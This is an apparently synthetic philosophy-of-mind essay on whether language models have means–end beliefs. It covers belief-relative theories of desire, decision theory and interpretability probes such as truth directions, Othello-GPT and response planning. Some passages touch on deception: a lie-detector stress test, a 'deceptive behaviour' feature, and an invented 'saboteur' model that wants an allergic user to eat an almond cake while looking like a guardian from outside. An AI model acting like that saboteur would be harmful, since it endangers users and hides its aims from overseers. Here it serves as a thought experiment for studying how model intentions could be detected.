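# Means–end beliefs in language models: whether planning and predicted consequences supply what an attribution of desire needs

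## What belief-relative accounts of desire require and what most probes read

A means–end belief, or instrumental belief, is a belief that doing a certain thing would bring about a certain outcome or make it more likely. Someone who goes to the fridge for a mango normally believes that going there is a way to get one. Many philosophical theories explain wanting something partly in terms of such beliefs. We can't tell what an agent wants from its behaviour without some idea of what it thinks that behaviour will lead to.

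Philosophers developed belief-relative accounts of desire for people and animals. Some now apply them to large language models, where, unlike with a person, researchers can inspect every number the model computes. Most of the well-known techniques for reading those numbers recover information about how things are, such as which squares of a game board hold black discs, where a city is, or whether a sentence is true. A means–end belief instead links something the agent could do to something that would follow.

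### Desire defined through action and belief

The simplest theory in the family leaves belief out. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Desire* (2009), Timothy Schroeder states it roughly as the view that an organism desires p just in case it is disposed to act so as to bring p about. An organism can have this disposition without acting on it. In his example, Janet craves a yellow mango but has none in the house and no inclination to go shopping. She still counts as desiring one because she would get it if that were more convenient. But this definition is too broad. A woman with a stutter is disposed to act in a way that produces stuttering, and it hardly follows that she wants to stutter.

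So Michael Smith and others prefer a version that refers to belief, on which to desire p is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring p about. Janet is disposed to try the fridge, the shop or a friend, depending on which she thinks will get her a mango. The woman who stutters is not disposed to do whatever she thinks would make her stutter. This definition explicitly includes a means–end belief, which is a belief that an outcome depends on an action. The desire is evident in how the agent uses that dependence to choose.

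Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), a paper on whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, quotes a passage from Robert Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984) that defines desire and belief in terms of each other. Someone desires that P if they are disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring P about if their beliefs were true. Someone believes that P if they are disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy their desires if P and their other beliefs were true.

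Beliefs about consequences enter this version less obviously, through the supposition. Say Janet opens an empty fridge, believing there are mangoes in it. Her action gets her nothing, but it would get her a mango if her beliefs were true, and that is why it counts as evidence that she wants one. Schroeder's formula requires a belief about what the action is likely to lead to, whereas Stalnaker's requires only that the action lead to that outcome in the world as the agent believes it to be. A belief about where the mangoes are, together with the ordinary workings of fridges, might be enough to meet Stalnaker's requirement. Either way, an interpreter has to know how actions and outcomes are connected in the world as the agent takes it to be.

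Stalnaker's definitions of belief and desire are also circular, as he accepts. Each is defined in terms of the other, so an interpreter must assign beliefs and desires together. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, describes a similar account, on which a state counts as desire because of the role it plays alongside belief in producing action, whatever it feels like.

Philosophers dispute the belief-relative account of desire, which holds, in Stalnaker's form or Smith's, that desire is a disposition to act as one's beliefs recommend. Schroeder reports an objection by Dennis Stampe about a tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make her double-fault and who, out of nerves, becomes disposed to serve that way. On this account, she desires to double-fault. One repair identifies desires with states whose function is to produce action, which avoids this result because her belief doesn't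 have the function of causing a double fault. Other critics point out that judging something good can move a person to act much as a desire does, and that the account doesn't distinguish the two. Some theories don't define desire in terms of action. On one, to desire p is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming that p. On Schroeder's own, it is to use representations of p to drive a kind of learning from reward. A system could in principle satisfy either theory without means–end beliefs, so the search for such beliefs in language models matters only to the extent that one accepts the belief-relative account. Schroeder's entry describes action-based theories as the most widely held.

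### What a language model does, and what counts as its action

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give a plain account of the machinery. A language model is a neural network that works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each token that might come next:

$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \text{token}_2, \ldots, \text{token}_{i-1})$$

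After "To be or not to", the model should give "be" most of the probability. A sampling procedure then picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the network, repeating until the answer is complete. In each cycle, the network turns every token into a list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer, using information from earlier tokens. These temporary numbers are the model's activations. Its weights, by contrast, are stored numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while someone uses the model. Engineers first train the network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, then train it further on sample conversations and human rankings of its answers.

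A language model's outputs can be treated as its actions, although the network itself produces only a probability distribution and a sampler picks the tokens. Each token affects everything that comes after it, and a run of tokens can form a sentence, an answer or a command to an outside tool such as a code editor. An option is any of these outputs, from a single token to a tool call, that the model could produce at a given point. An outcome is whatever follows an output, whether later text, a user's reply, a tool's result or, during training, a reward.

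*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) says that models do no long-term planning and have no robust way of changing the world to get what they want. That description is now dated. Two years later, Goldstein and Levinstein (the same Levinstein) describe coding agents, which are language models with access to files and other tools, that break a large task into smaller ones, run tests and try again when a plan fails. They also reject the objection that text is too limited a medium for action, because they think a human who only ever exchanged text could still have beliefs and desires.

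### Reading activations, and why reading is not enough

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read a property off a model's activations. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a typical one. They feed the model sentences with known truth values and record the activation vector *h* at the final token, in a given layer. Then they fit a vector *w* so that

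$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big)$$

comes out near 1 for true sentences and near 0 for false ones. Here μ is the average activation over the training sentences, and σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The vector *w* picks out a direction in the space of activations. If the probe also sorts sentences that it never met in training, that direction carries information about truth.

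A researcher using a probe decides beforehand what to look for. Sparse autoencoders, a newer technique, need no labels. They break activations down into a large dictionary of features, which are directions or units that each respond to an identifiable concept. Goldstein and Levinstein mention that the technique yielded thousands of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including ones for code errors and for deceptive behaviour. Researchers can then steer the model by adding, removing or rescaling a feature during generation to see how the output changes.

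Steering and similar interventions matter because decoding alone establishes little. Suppose a model stores only the list of moves in a game and has no representation of the board. A powerful enough probe could learn the rules during its own training and compute the board from the moves. It would score very well even though the board was represented only in the probe. Millière and Buckner therefore put two conditions on representation. The activations must carry the information, which a probe can test, and the model must rely on that information in producing its output, which takes an intervention to test. For example, when researchers erased information about grammatical number (singular or plural) from a model's activations, the model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects.

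A representation also has to be capable of being wrong, and Millière and Buckner describe a test for this. When the model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, researchers can check whether the probe reads "plural", then edit the activations towards "singular" and see whether the model writes the correct verb. If the probe reads "plural" and the edit corrects the verb, the mistake probably came from a false internal representation, which is about as close as work on grammar gets to showing that a model has a false belief.

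### Boards, maps and truth values

The most famous probing result comes from the board game Othello. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a small model, Othello-GPT, on nothing but lists of moves, with no description of the rules or the board. It learned to produce mostly legal moves. Probes on its activations classified each of the sixty-four squares as black, white or blank with an error rate of only 1.7 percent. When the researchers edited the activations as if a square had been flipped, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. So the activations carry information about the board, and the model uses that information to predict moves. But Millière and Buckner cite later analyses according to which Othello-GPT has learned a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules that together usually produce the right answer.

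In 2024, Gurnee and Tegmark found something similar in ordinary language models. They probed the Llama-2 models on the names of places and events and recovered geographical coordinates and dates. The places resemble a map of the world when plotted along the directions the probes found. The result held across differently worded prompts, and some individual neurons tracked position in space or time.

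Truth has been harder to probe. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on a model's activations to separate true sentences from false ones, and it did so with impressive accuracy. But their sentences contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60. It stayed poor even after the classifier was trained on some other negated sentences, which showed that it was not detecting truth. Marks and Tegmark did better with a linear direction that worked across topics, and shifting activations along it changed whether the model labeled statements true or false. Bürger and colleagues (2024) traced the failure on negated sentences to a mixture of two directions, one for truth and one whose meaning flips when a sentence contains "not".

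### When a decoded state counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein drew on these failures to propose four conditions that a representation should satisfy, each to some degree, before anyone treats it as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy means that the decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer. It matters because, if attributing beliefs to the model explains anything, true beliefs should explain some of its success. The criterion is limited because usable test sets contain only settled facts, and many other properties, such as being easy to verify online, coincide with truth on those facts.

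Coherence covers consistency, stability under rewording and extension to logical combinations. A model that believes Paris is in France should disbelieve that Paris is not in France, and the same method of reading beliefs should work on "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test coherence without knowing which claims are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but it must be one or the other. Coherence alone is too weak a condition, because a probe that tracks "most Westerners believe this" instead of truth would be coherent enough to pass.

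Uniformity requires that one decoding method work across subjects, such as cities, numbers and job applicants. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this is a pragmatic condition, since a model could track truth in a different way for each subject. But a uniform representation would be very useful, because researchers could use it to read the model's beliefs about questions whose answers they don't know.

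Finally, use means that the model draws on the representation, in a way suited to a belief, when it computes its output. In their example, a model advises someone who is about to walk out into the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. If pushing its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood switches the advice to the newspaper, the representation was functioning as a belief. They add that what a model does depends on more than its beliefs, since an honest model and a deceitful one would both benefit from true beliefs but behave quite differently.

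The umbrella case is an invented illustration, but of all their examples it comes closest to a means–end belief, because it involves a means, an end and a choice. However, the means is carrying the umbrella, which is the user's action. The model's action is to recommend carrying it, and the illustration includes no belief about what that recommendation will lead to.

### Truth probes in 2025 and 2026

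Recent research bears mainly on uniformity, and the results are mixed. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that truth probes trained on one task often fail on another. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) rewords statements so that they keep their meaning but look less and less like anything in the training text, and attributes what earlier probes had found to "superficial resemblance."

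Poulis and colleagues give the most detailed account of where truth probes fail. They trained probes at every layer of several Llama and Gemma models and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" is near-perfect by layer 4. Between layers 4 and 10, the same kind of probe scores about 0 on negated sentences, which means it almost always ranks the false ones above the true ones, but this problem disappears in the middle layers. For arithmetic, and for statements that require counting how many cities on a list are in a given country, truth becomes readable only much later in the network. Telling the model to assess correctness also changes the truth direction. They conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly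 for recalled facts and become unreliable when the model has to compute and hold intermediate results.

By contrast, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, than probes trained on MMLU itself. *DRIFT* (2026) trained a detector of factual truthfulness on each of four datasets in turn and tested it on the others. Most scores fell between 72 and 88 out of 100 when the detector used only the question, and between 75 and 93 when it also had the answer. Part of the disagreement may come from differences in what counts as a new domain, since moving from one set of factual questions to another is a smaller change than moving from recall to three-step arithmetic.

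*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the findings. Its experiments first extract directions that work for all the kinds of truth under study, then remove them and train new probes on what remains. The new probes still work well in their own domain but drop towards chance in the others, so models seem to have both general and domain-specific truth directions. How a probe is trained also matters. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that an established truth probe performed close to chance when the model spoke as a persona with anti-factual views. Reading the activations at the end of the model's turn, instead of at the last token of the statement, improved performance markedly, and a better mix of training questions improved it further.

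As of 2026, truth probes detect a real signal, at least for simple recalled facts and with a well-chosen layer and training set. But nobody has a truth direction that is reliable for unfamiliar kinds of statements.

### What the models represent and what they are disposed to do

Goldstein and Levinstein are more optimistic about representation than this record might suggest, partly because their case does not depend on truth probes. They argue that language models meet the requirements of all the leading philosophical theories of representation. These theories variously require that internal states carry information, cause behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, or owe their role to a process of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein's main evidence includes Othello-GPT and the maps of places and dates.

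They hesitate over whether models act consistently enough to have beliefs and desires. Stalnaker's account requires dispositions stable enough that promoting a goal is the best explanation of what the system does, and small changes to a prompt can change a model's behaviour a great deal. They regard this instability as potentially the most serious threat to crediting models with beliefs and desires. Coding agents look goal-directed over long stretches, but the user supplies the goal, and a typical session starts without any memory of the last. They sketch two replies to the problem of instability. Each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so that one instance wants to win at chess and another has no interest in the game. Or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the varied behaviour. They leave the matter open and suggest testing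 how well a model's strategies in games survive changes to the prompt.

The second reply, that a model flatters one user and corrects another because it wants to please both, assumes that the model expects flattery to please the first and correction to please the second. No board probe, map probe or truth probe could confirm that. A probe on Othello-GPT recovers where the discs are, but not what the board would look like after each available move, and Millière and Buckner find no evidence that the model uses its internal board to play out future sequences of moves. A map probe recovers where Paris is, which does not depend on anything the model might write.

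Truth probes look more promising, because a means–end belief can be put into a sentence, such as "if this answer recommends the umbrella, the user will take it". But the standard training sets consist of sentences about cities, translations, sums and similar topics whose truth is already known. To label sentences about the model's own options, someone would have to produce each option and record what followed. Applying an existing probe to these sentences without such labels would assume a uniformity across kinds of sentence that the results of 2025 and 2026 put in doubt. Probes trained on static facts can therefore capture much of how a model takes the world to be and still miss what it expects to follow from its own output.

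## Why static facts do not settle what a model wants

An interpreter can know what a model believes about the world and see what it writes, yet still be unable to tell whether it wanted a certain outcome or wanted to avoid it. The interpreter also needs to know the outcome contrast, which is the difference between how likely the model takes the outcome to be under one option and under another.

### What one choice reveals

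Suppose an agent has two options, A and B, and cares about only one outcome, O. Let O have utility v for the agent and its absence have utility 0. Then v is positive if the agent wants O and negative if it wants to avoid O. We can set the absence at 0 because utilities only measure options against one another and have no natural zero, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains.

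An option's expected utility is the average worth of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each one is if the agent takes that option. Here the terms for O's absence vanish, which leaves

$$EU(A) = v \cdot P(O \text{ if } A), \qquad EU(B) = v \cdot P(O \text{ if } B)$$

An agent that chooses by expected utility therefore prefers A to B exactly when

$$v \cdot \big[P(O \text{ if } A) - P(O \text{ if } B)\big] > 0$$

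The bracket is the outcome contrast. The agent's choice shows that the product is positive, so v and the contrast must have the same sign. The agent therefore wants O if the contrast is positive and wants to avoid O if it is negative. An interpreter who doesn't know the sign of the contrast can't infer the sign of the desire from the choice. If the contrast is zero, no value of v can explain the preference.

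In an invented example, a user who has told a language model about a nut allergy asks how to serve a cake made with ground almonds. The model could just explain how to slice the cake, but it warns the user about the almonds. Researchers probe its activations and confirm that it represents both the allergy and the nuts. Let O be the outcome that the user refrains from eating the cake.

What a model's warning about the nuts in a cake suggests about its desires depends on what the model expects the warning to do. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.9 that the user will abstain if it warns and 0.3 if it doesn't. The contrast is 0.6, and the warning suggests that the model wants the user to abstain. But suppose this user resents advice and tends to do the opposite, so that the model's probabilities are 0.2 with a warning and 0.3 without. The contrast is now −0.1, and the same warning suggests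 that the model wants the user to eat the cake. If both probabilities are 0.3, the model expects the warning to make no difference to what the user eats, so its desire must concern something else, such as a good rating from whoever reviews the conversation. The user's allergy and the nuts in the cake are the same in each case, so probes for those facts can't distinguish the models.

The word "suggests" matters because a model may care about several outcomes at once. If their values simply add up, the choice shows only that

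$$\sum_i v_i \cdot \big[P(O_i \text{ if } A) - P(O_i \text{ if } B)\big] > 0$$

Suppose the model values the user's abstaining and a good rating equally, at 1 each. It expects the warning to lower the chance of abstaining by 0.1 and raise the chance of a good rating by 0.4. The expected net gain is 0.3, so it warns, even though it wants the user to abstain and expects the warning to make that less likely. The algebra also assumes that the model chooses based on its expectations. If it warns out of trained habit, regardless of what it expects, we can't infer anything about v from the warning.

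Watching more choices doesn't by itself remove the ambiguity. Suppose a guardian wants the user to abstain, and a saboteur wants just as much for the user to eat the cake. Suppose also that wherever the guardian gives abstaining a probability of p, the saboteur gives it 1 − p. If abstaining is worth v to the guardian and −v to the saboteur, the guardian's expected utility for an option is vp and the saboteur's is −v(1 − p), or vp − v. These differ only by a constant, so the two rank every set of options identically, and no record of their choices could tell them apart. Knowing one of their expectations would be enough to do so. If both could cancel the cake order through a tool, and we knew that both expected cancelling to keep the user from eating the cake, the guardian would cancel and the saboteur would not.

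### Savage and Jeffrey on acts and outcomes

Decision theorists have several ways of writing down the beliefs that connect acts to outcomes. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage treats an act as a function from states of the world to outcomes. A state is something outside the agent's control, such as rain, and an outcome is something the agent cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of going for a stroll without an umbrella, an act that yields a miserable wet stroll if it rains and a very comfortable one if it doesn't. Beliefs attach to states and desires to outcomes. The expected utility of an act f is

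$$U(f) = \sum_i u(f(s_i)) \cdot P(s_i)$$

where f(sᵢ) is the outcome of the act in state sᵢ. For the cake, the states could be four ways the user might be disposed:

| | Heeds warnings | Abstains anyway | Eats anyway | Does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | abstains | abstains | eats | eats |
| Don't warn | eats | abstains | eats | abstains |

With probabilities of 0.65, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.05, the chance of abstaining is 0.9 after a warning and 0.3 without one, as in the first version of the example. The "abstains anyway" column adds the same amount to both figures, so the difference between them is the probability that the user heeds warnings minus the probability that the user does the opposite. In this framework, the effect the model expects its warning to have depends on its beliefs about what kind of user it has.

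Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, they determine a unique set of probabilities for the states, and determine the utilities up to a choice of zero and unit. To use this theorem to recover a model's means–end beliefs from its choices, without examining its internals, we would need its preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states. Some of these assignments describe acts that nobody could choose, such as one that produces a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains, so we could never observe the model choosing them.

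A worse difficulty is that one of Savage's axioms is plausible only if the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. Someone deciding whether to give up smoking can't use "I live to eighty" as a state, since smoking affects its probability. They have to use something like how their body is disposed to react to smoke. For the same reason, "the user abstains" can't be a state in the table above. An interpreter who sets up the table must already know which facts the agent regards as independent of its acts, which is much of what the interpreter wanted to find out.

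Richard Jeffrey's theory, published in 1965, does without the separation into acts, states and outcomes. Everything an agent believes or desires is a proposition, and an act is a proposition that the agent can make true. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the different ways in which p could be true, the desirability of p is

$$Des(p) = \sum_i Des(p_i) \cdot P(p_i \mid p)$$

In Jeffrey's theory, a means–end belief is a conditional probability, such as the probability that the user abstains given that the model warns. An agent can describe its problem as it sees it, without states that are independent of its acts, but its preferences then reveal less about its beliefs. Ethan Bolker's theorem for Jeffrey's system shows that the same preferences can fit two probability functions that disagree even about which of two propositions is more probable. James Joyce, a defender of causal decision theory, thinks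 this is right, because reasonable conditions on preference shouldn't be enough to determine what someone believes. If he is right, we have more reason to look for evidence of a model's beliefs outside its choices.

### Expecting an outcome and expecting to cause it

A conditional probability measures how strongly one thing indicates another, which may differ from how strongly the first influences the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with two isolated players who can each cooperate or not. Each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. The players also think alike and know it, so if one cooperates, that is excellent evidence that the other will too, but it does not cause the other to cooperate.

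The same gap can arise in the cake example. Suppose cautious users abstain 90 percent of the time and careless users 10 percent, whether or not they are warned. Suppose also that 80 percent of warned users are cautious, perhaps because cautious users ask more questions, but only 20 percent of unwarned users are. Then 74 percent of warned users abstain, compared with 26 percent of unwarned users. A model could learn both figures from records of such conversations and predict accurately from them, even though the warnings have no effect. If it already knew that a user was cautious, it would predict a 90 percent chance of abstaining with or without a warning.

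Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, separated the two kinds of expectation. They write that someone weighing a major decision should ask what would happen if they performed each act. The answers are counterfactuals of the form "If I were to do a, then c would happen". Following a suggestion of Stalnaker's, they calculate an act's utility from the probabilities of these counterfactuals. They calculate its value as news from conditional probabilities. For the twins, the probability that the other cooperates given that I do is high. But nothing I do can affect the other's choice, so the probability of "if I were to cooperate, the other would" is just the unconditional probability that the other cooperates.

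David Lewis's version, in *Causal decision theory* (1981), uses what he called dependency hypotheses. Each is a maximally specific account of how the things an agent cares about do and don't depend causally on what it does now. The agent spreads its belief over these hypotheses and calculates

$$EU(A) = \sum_i P(K_i) \cdot u(K_i \,\&\, A)$$

where each Kᵢ is a dependency hypothesis. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, shows that, on some simplifying assumptions, a dependency hypothesis is just a set of counterfactuals, one for each option. The columns of the cake table can serve as examples. "Heeds warnings" amounts to "if I warned, the user would abstain, and if I didn't, the user would eat".

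Lewis didn't assume that there is always a fact about what would happen. Gallow illustrates the problem with assuming one by using a coin bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if won. If it is indeterminate how the coin would land, both "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" get a probability of zero, so the simple formula gives this terrible bet an expected utility of zero, as if it were harmless. Lewis's counterfactuals specify what the chances would be. This is the more natural choice for a language model, since a user's reply to a given sentence may be a matter of chance.

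Philosophers dispute which kind of expectation ought to guide a rational agent, but an interpreter has to find out which kind actually guides a particular agent. When a twin cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma, a desire for the other's cooperation could explain the choice if the twin goes by conditional probabilities. It can't explain the choice if the twin goes by counterfactuals, because the other would then be equally likely to cooperate whatever the twin chose.

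### Whether a consequence is just another fact

One could object that this exaggerates how much means–end beliefs differ from other beliefs. "If I say this, that will follow" is also a claim about the world. Enough static facts about the user, together with the causal laws governing how people react, would entail it. So a model that represented those facts and laws would already have the means–end belief, and we would not need to look for anything more.

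Stalnaker's account of belief makes this objection hard to dismiss. On his view, the content of a belief is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Suppose the model believes the static facts and the causal laws, and together these entail that warning the user would lead the user to abstain. Then every world that fits everything the model believes is one where the facts and laws hold, and therefore one where warning the user would lead the user to abstain. So the model believes this consequence without having to infer it, because on this account beliefs are closed under entailment. And Stalnaker's definition of desire concerns only what an action would bring about if the agent's beliefs were true.

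As the objection says, a static belief can contain a means–end belief. "This user heeds warnings" describes a person, but it also implies what a warning would do, so a probe that could read this belief would be detecting a belief about how the outcome depends on the warning. But the user's allergy and the nuts in the cake don't entail that the user heeds warnings, because an allergic user could obey a warning about an almond cake, ignore it or defy it. The facts that researchers have usually probed, such as board positions and the locations of cities, are even further from determining what a model's output will lead to.

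Even a model that represented everything needed might fail to combine it. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, describes making a chess move that lets his opponent force checkmate in two. If someone had explained the danger step by step, starting with where the opponent's bishop could go, he would already have known each step. Yet he didn't see that the move would allow checkmate. Schwarz calls this a problem of access, not of ignorance. He also missed a consequence of his own possible action, in a game whose rules and position he fully knew.

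The best-known way to reconcile such cases with Stalnaker's picture, and one he favours himself, is to say that beliefs are fragmented, so that an agent can use some information for one purpose but not for another. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, compare an ordinary phone book, sorted by name, with one sorted by number. Both contain the same listings, but only the second lets a reader quickly find out whose number 545-3899 is. Similarly, Jack can immediately answer "apartment 23-H" when asked where Beatrice Ogden lives, but he cannot answer when asked who lives in 23-H. Elga and Rayo therefore describe a mind with an access table, which lists choice situations and the information available to the agent in each.

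The interpreter therefore needs the contrast between outcomes that is available to the model when it makes the choice. In Elga and Rayo (2021), *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, an agent has a separate set of probabilities for each choice condition, and expected utility is calculated with the set for the agent's current condition. A model might answer correctly when asked whether warnings put people off cake, but have no access to that information while writing advice for the allergic user. A probe applied during the question would then find a belief that played no part in the advice.

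The access reply has limits. Schwarz points out that people who can combine two or three facts often fail with seven or eight, so fragmentation may be too crude a model of what goes wrong. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from an alternative that explains limited access by how thinkers process their representations. Access also doesn't require anything to be stored in advance. Elga and Rayo borrow a comparison with book buyers who want fast delivery and don't care whether the seller keeps the book in a warehouse or prints it on demand. A model could likewise compute a warning's effects only when they are needed. Finally, whether any particular model is fragmented is an empirical question, which the possibility of fragmentation doesn't settle.

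### The lost hiker

Another reply to the entailment objection applies even to an agent that recognizes every consequence of its beliefs. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) imagines a hiker lost in a wilderness he has written a guide to. He wants to leave, and he believes that the Mt. Tallac trail is the best route out from Gilmore Lake. He is standing beside that lake with the trail in front of him, but he doesn't move, because for all he knows he is at Clyde Lake or Eagle Lake. He sets off only when he comes to believe that *this* is the Mt. Tallac trail.

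The hiker has a means–end belief all along, but he doesn't act on it because he hasn't connected it with anything he can do where he stands. Perry calls the missing beliefs, about who and where one is and what time it is, locating beliefs. He argues that descriptions without words like "I", "this" and "now" can't replace them. He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, and stopped only when he realised that he was that shopper. Believing that John Perry was making a mess wouldn't have stopped him unless he also believed that he was John Perry.

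Perry also imagines giving the lost author a true-or-false exam before and after he works out where he is. The author changes his answer to "That is Gilmore Lake in front of me" but not to "Mt. Tallac is higher than either of the Maggie Peaks." Training sets for truth probes consist almost entirely of sentences like the one about Mt. Tallac. A model could represent as true that an assistant who mentions the almonds will keep an allergic user from eating the cake. But this would not help explain the model's warning unless the model also took itself to be that assistant and took mentioning the almonds to be something it could do now.

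Decision theorists allow for this requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an agent as deliberating about first-person propositions, represented by possible worlds with a marked centre that shows who is deciding, where and when. But philosophers disagree about how much the requirement depends on indexicals, the words and thoughts like "I" and "now" whose reference shifts with the thinker. Ruth Millikan argues in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990) that the relations to the world an agent must take into account when acting are not, in general, the relations between an indexical and what it refers to. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, maintains that there are essential indexicals in the sense he meant. Research on a language model doesn't have to settle this, because the model's representation of an option has to connect with the process that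 produces its own next words whether or not it has anything like a thought of "I". Without that connection, the model is like the hiker who has a correct guidebook but doesn't know which trail is in front of him.

### Four things to look for

Researchers looking for means–end beliefs inside a model can check separately whether it represents an option, an outcome, and how the outcome depends on the option, and whether it uses that dependence to choose.

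To represent an option, the model's activations must carry information about an output that the model could produce at that point, such as the warning before the model writes its first word. A contrast needs at least two options, so the researcher must also look for information about outputs that the model considers but never writes. The model must also represent each option as something it could produce itself, as the hiker example shows.

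The outcome comes after the model's output, and a researcher has to distinguish it from present facts that correlate with it. If allergic users usually abstain, a probe meant to detect "the user will abstain" might instead detect "the user has an allergy".

Finding that a model represents both an option and an outcome does not show that it represents the outcome as depending on the option. A model might represent both its coming warning and the user's abstaining, yet give abstaining a probability of 0.9 whether or not it warns. To find a dependence, researchers must compare the probabilities the model gives the same outcome under different options. They must also check whether the model predicts that the option will cause the outcome or only accompany it. Warnings might accompany abstaining, for example, because cautious users attract warnings and would abstain anyway.

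Finally, the contrast has to affect what the model does. If the model warns because it wants the user to abstain, then lowering its contrast from 0.6 to −0.1, with its other expectations and its desires unchanged, should make it less inclined to warn. A model that warned just as readily might represent the consequences of its warning accurately but still be acting out of habit or to bring about some other outcome. Only an experiment that changes the expectation itself could show whether the warning depends on it.

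## Reading a model's coming output from its activations

A model's coming output is the easiest part of a means–end belief to probe for, because the text the model goes on to write provides the labels. Researchers save the model's activations at some point, let it continue writing, and train a probe to predict the later text from the saved activations. Several groups have done this successfully since 2023, sometimes with activations computed before the first word of the answer. They disagree about whether this shows that the model plans.

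### A few tokens ahead

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked how far ahead they could read the output of GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, from the activations of one token at one layer. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J continues with "New York City". Its activations at "in" must carry information about "New", the next word, but not necessarily about "York".

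They first tried simple linear maps from those activations to later tokens. They did better by transplanting the activations into a second run of the same model, on an unrelated prompt, and checking whether this run produced the original continuation. The best results came from a prompt of ten artificial tokens, trained to bring out as much of the information as possible, which predicted later tokens with a little over 48 percent accuracy at best. Simple statistics about which tokens tend to follow which predicted the token after next with 20 percent accuracy. Middle layers were best for predicting later tokens, and the last layer was best for the next one. Accuracy on the token after next rose with the model's confidence in its next token, from 26 percent where that confidence was below 0.3 to 95 percent where it was above 0.9.

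Two choices made the task easier. Pal and colleagues tested only places in a text where GPT-J had correctly predicted the next token. To test tokens further ahead, they gave the second run the tokens in between, so it already had "New" when it had to produce "York". They also stopped at four tokens and studied only one model.

### Properties of a whole answer

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked much further ahead. They saved a model's activations for the prompt, had it answer by always choosing the most probable next token, and recorded one property of the finished answer. Then they trained a small neural network with one hidden layer to predict that property from the activations. They did this for six properties, none of which can be determined from the answer's first token.

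| Property of the answer | What the model had to do | Source of the prompts | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | Follow an ordinary instruction | UltraChat, AlpacaEval | no correlation |
| Number of reasoning steps | Solve a maths problem step by step | GSM8K, MATH | no correlation |
| Choice of animal | Continue a story with a new animal character | TinyStories, ROCStories | 1 in 4 |
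| Final answer | Explain briefly, then choose an option | CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA | 1 in 5 |
| Whether the final answer is correct | Analyse a hard question, then choose an option | MedMCQA, ARC-Challenge | 1 in 2 |
| Whether the model's verdict is correct | Discuss a statement, then agree or disagree | CREAK, FEVER | 1 in 2 |

Dong and colleagues call the fifth property "answer confidence", but what they measured was whether the answer turned out to be right.

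The models were Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, each in a base version and a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. For length and reasoning steps, the predictions correlated strongly with the true values in the fine-tuned models and more weakly in the base models. On the other four properties, both kinds of model scored well above chance. Probes trained on prompts from one source also worked on prompts from the other, but less accurately. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) repeated the animal test in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. Their probe's F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy where 1 is perfect) was 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer of Llama-3-8B except the first. It was near 0.6 for two of the newer Qwen3 models and below 0.5 for the rest.

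The probes could also be very small. About eight hidden units were enough to predict whether an answer would be correct, 16 to predict length and steps, and 32 to predict animals and final answers. This counts against the worry, familiar from Othello-GPT, that a powerful probe computes the prediction itself instead of reading it from the model's activations. Within each model family, probes scored better on the length and animal tasks when the model was larger (up to 72 billion parameters), but size did not predict scores across families.

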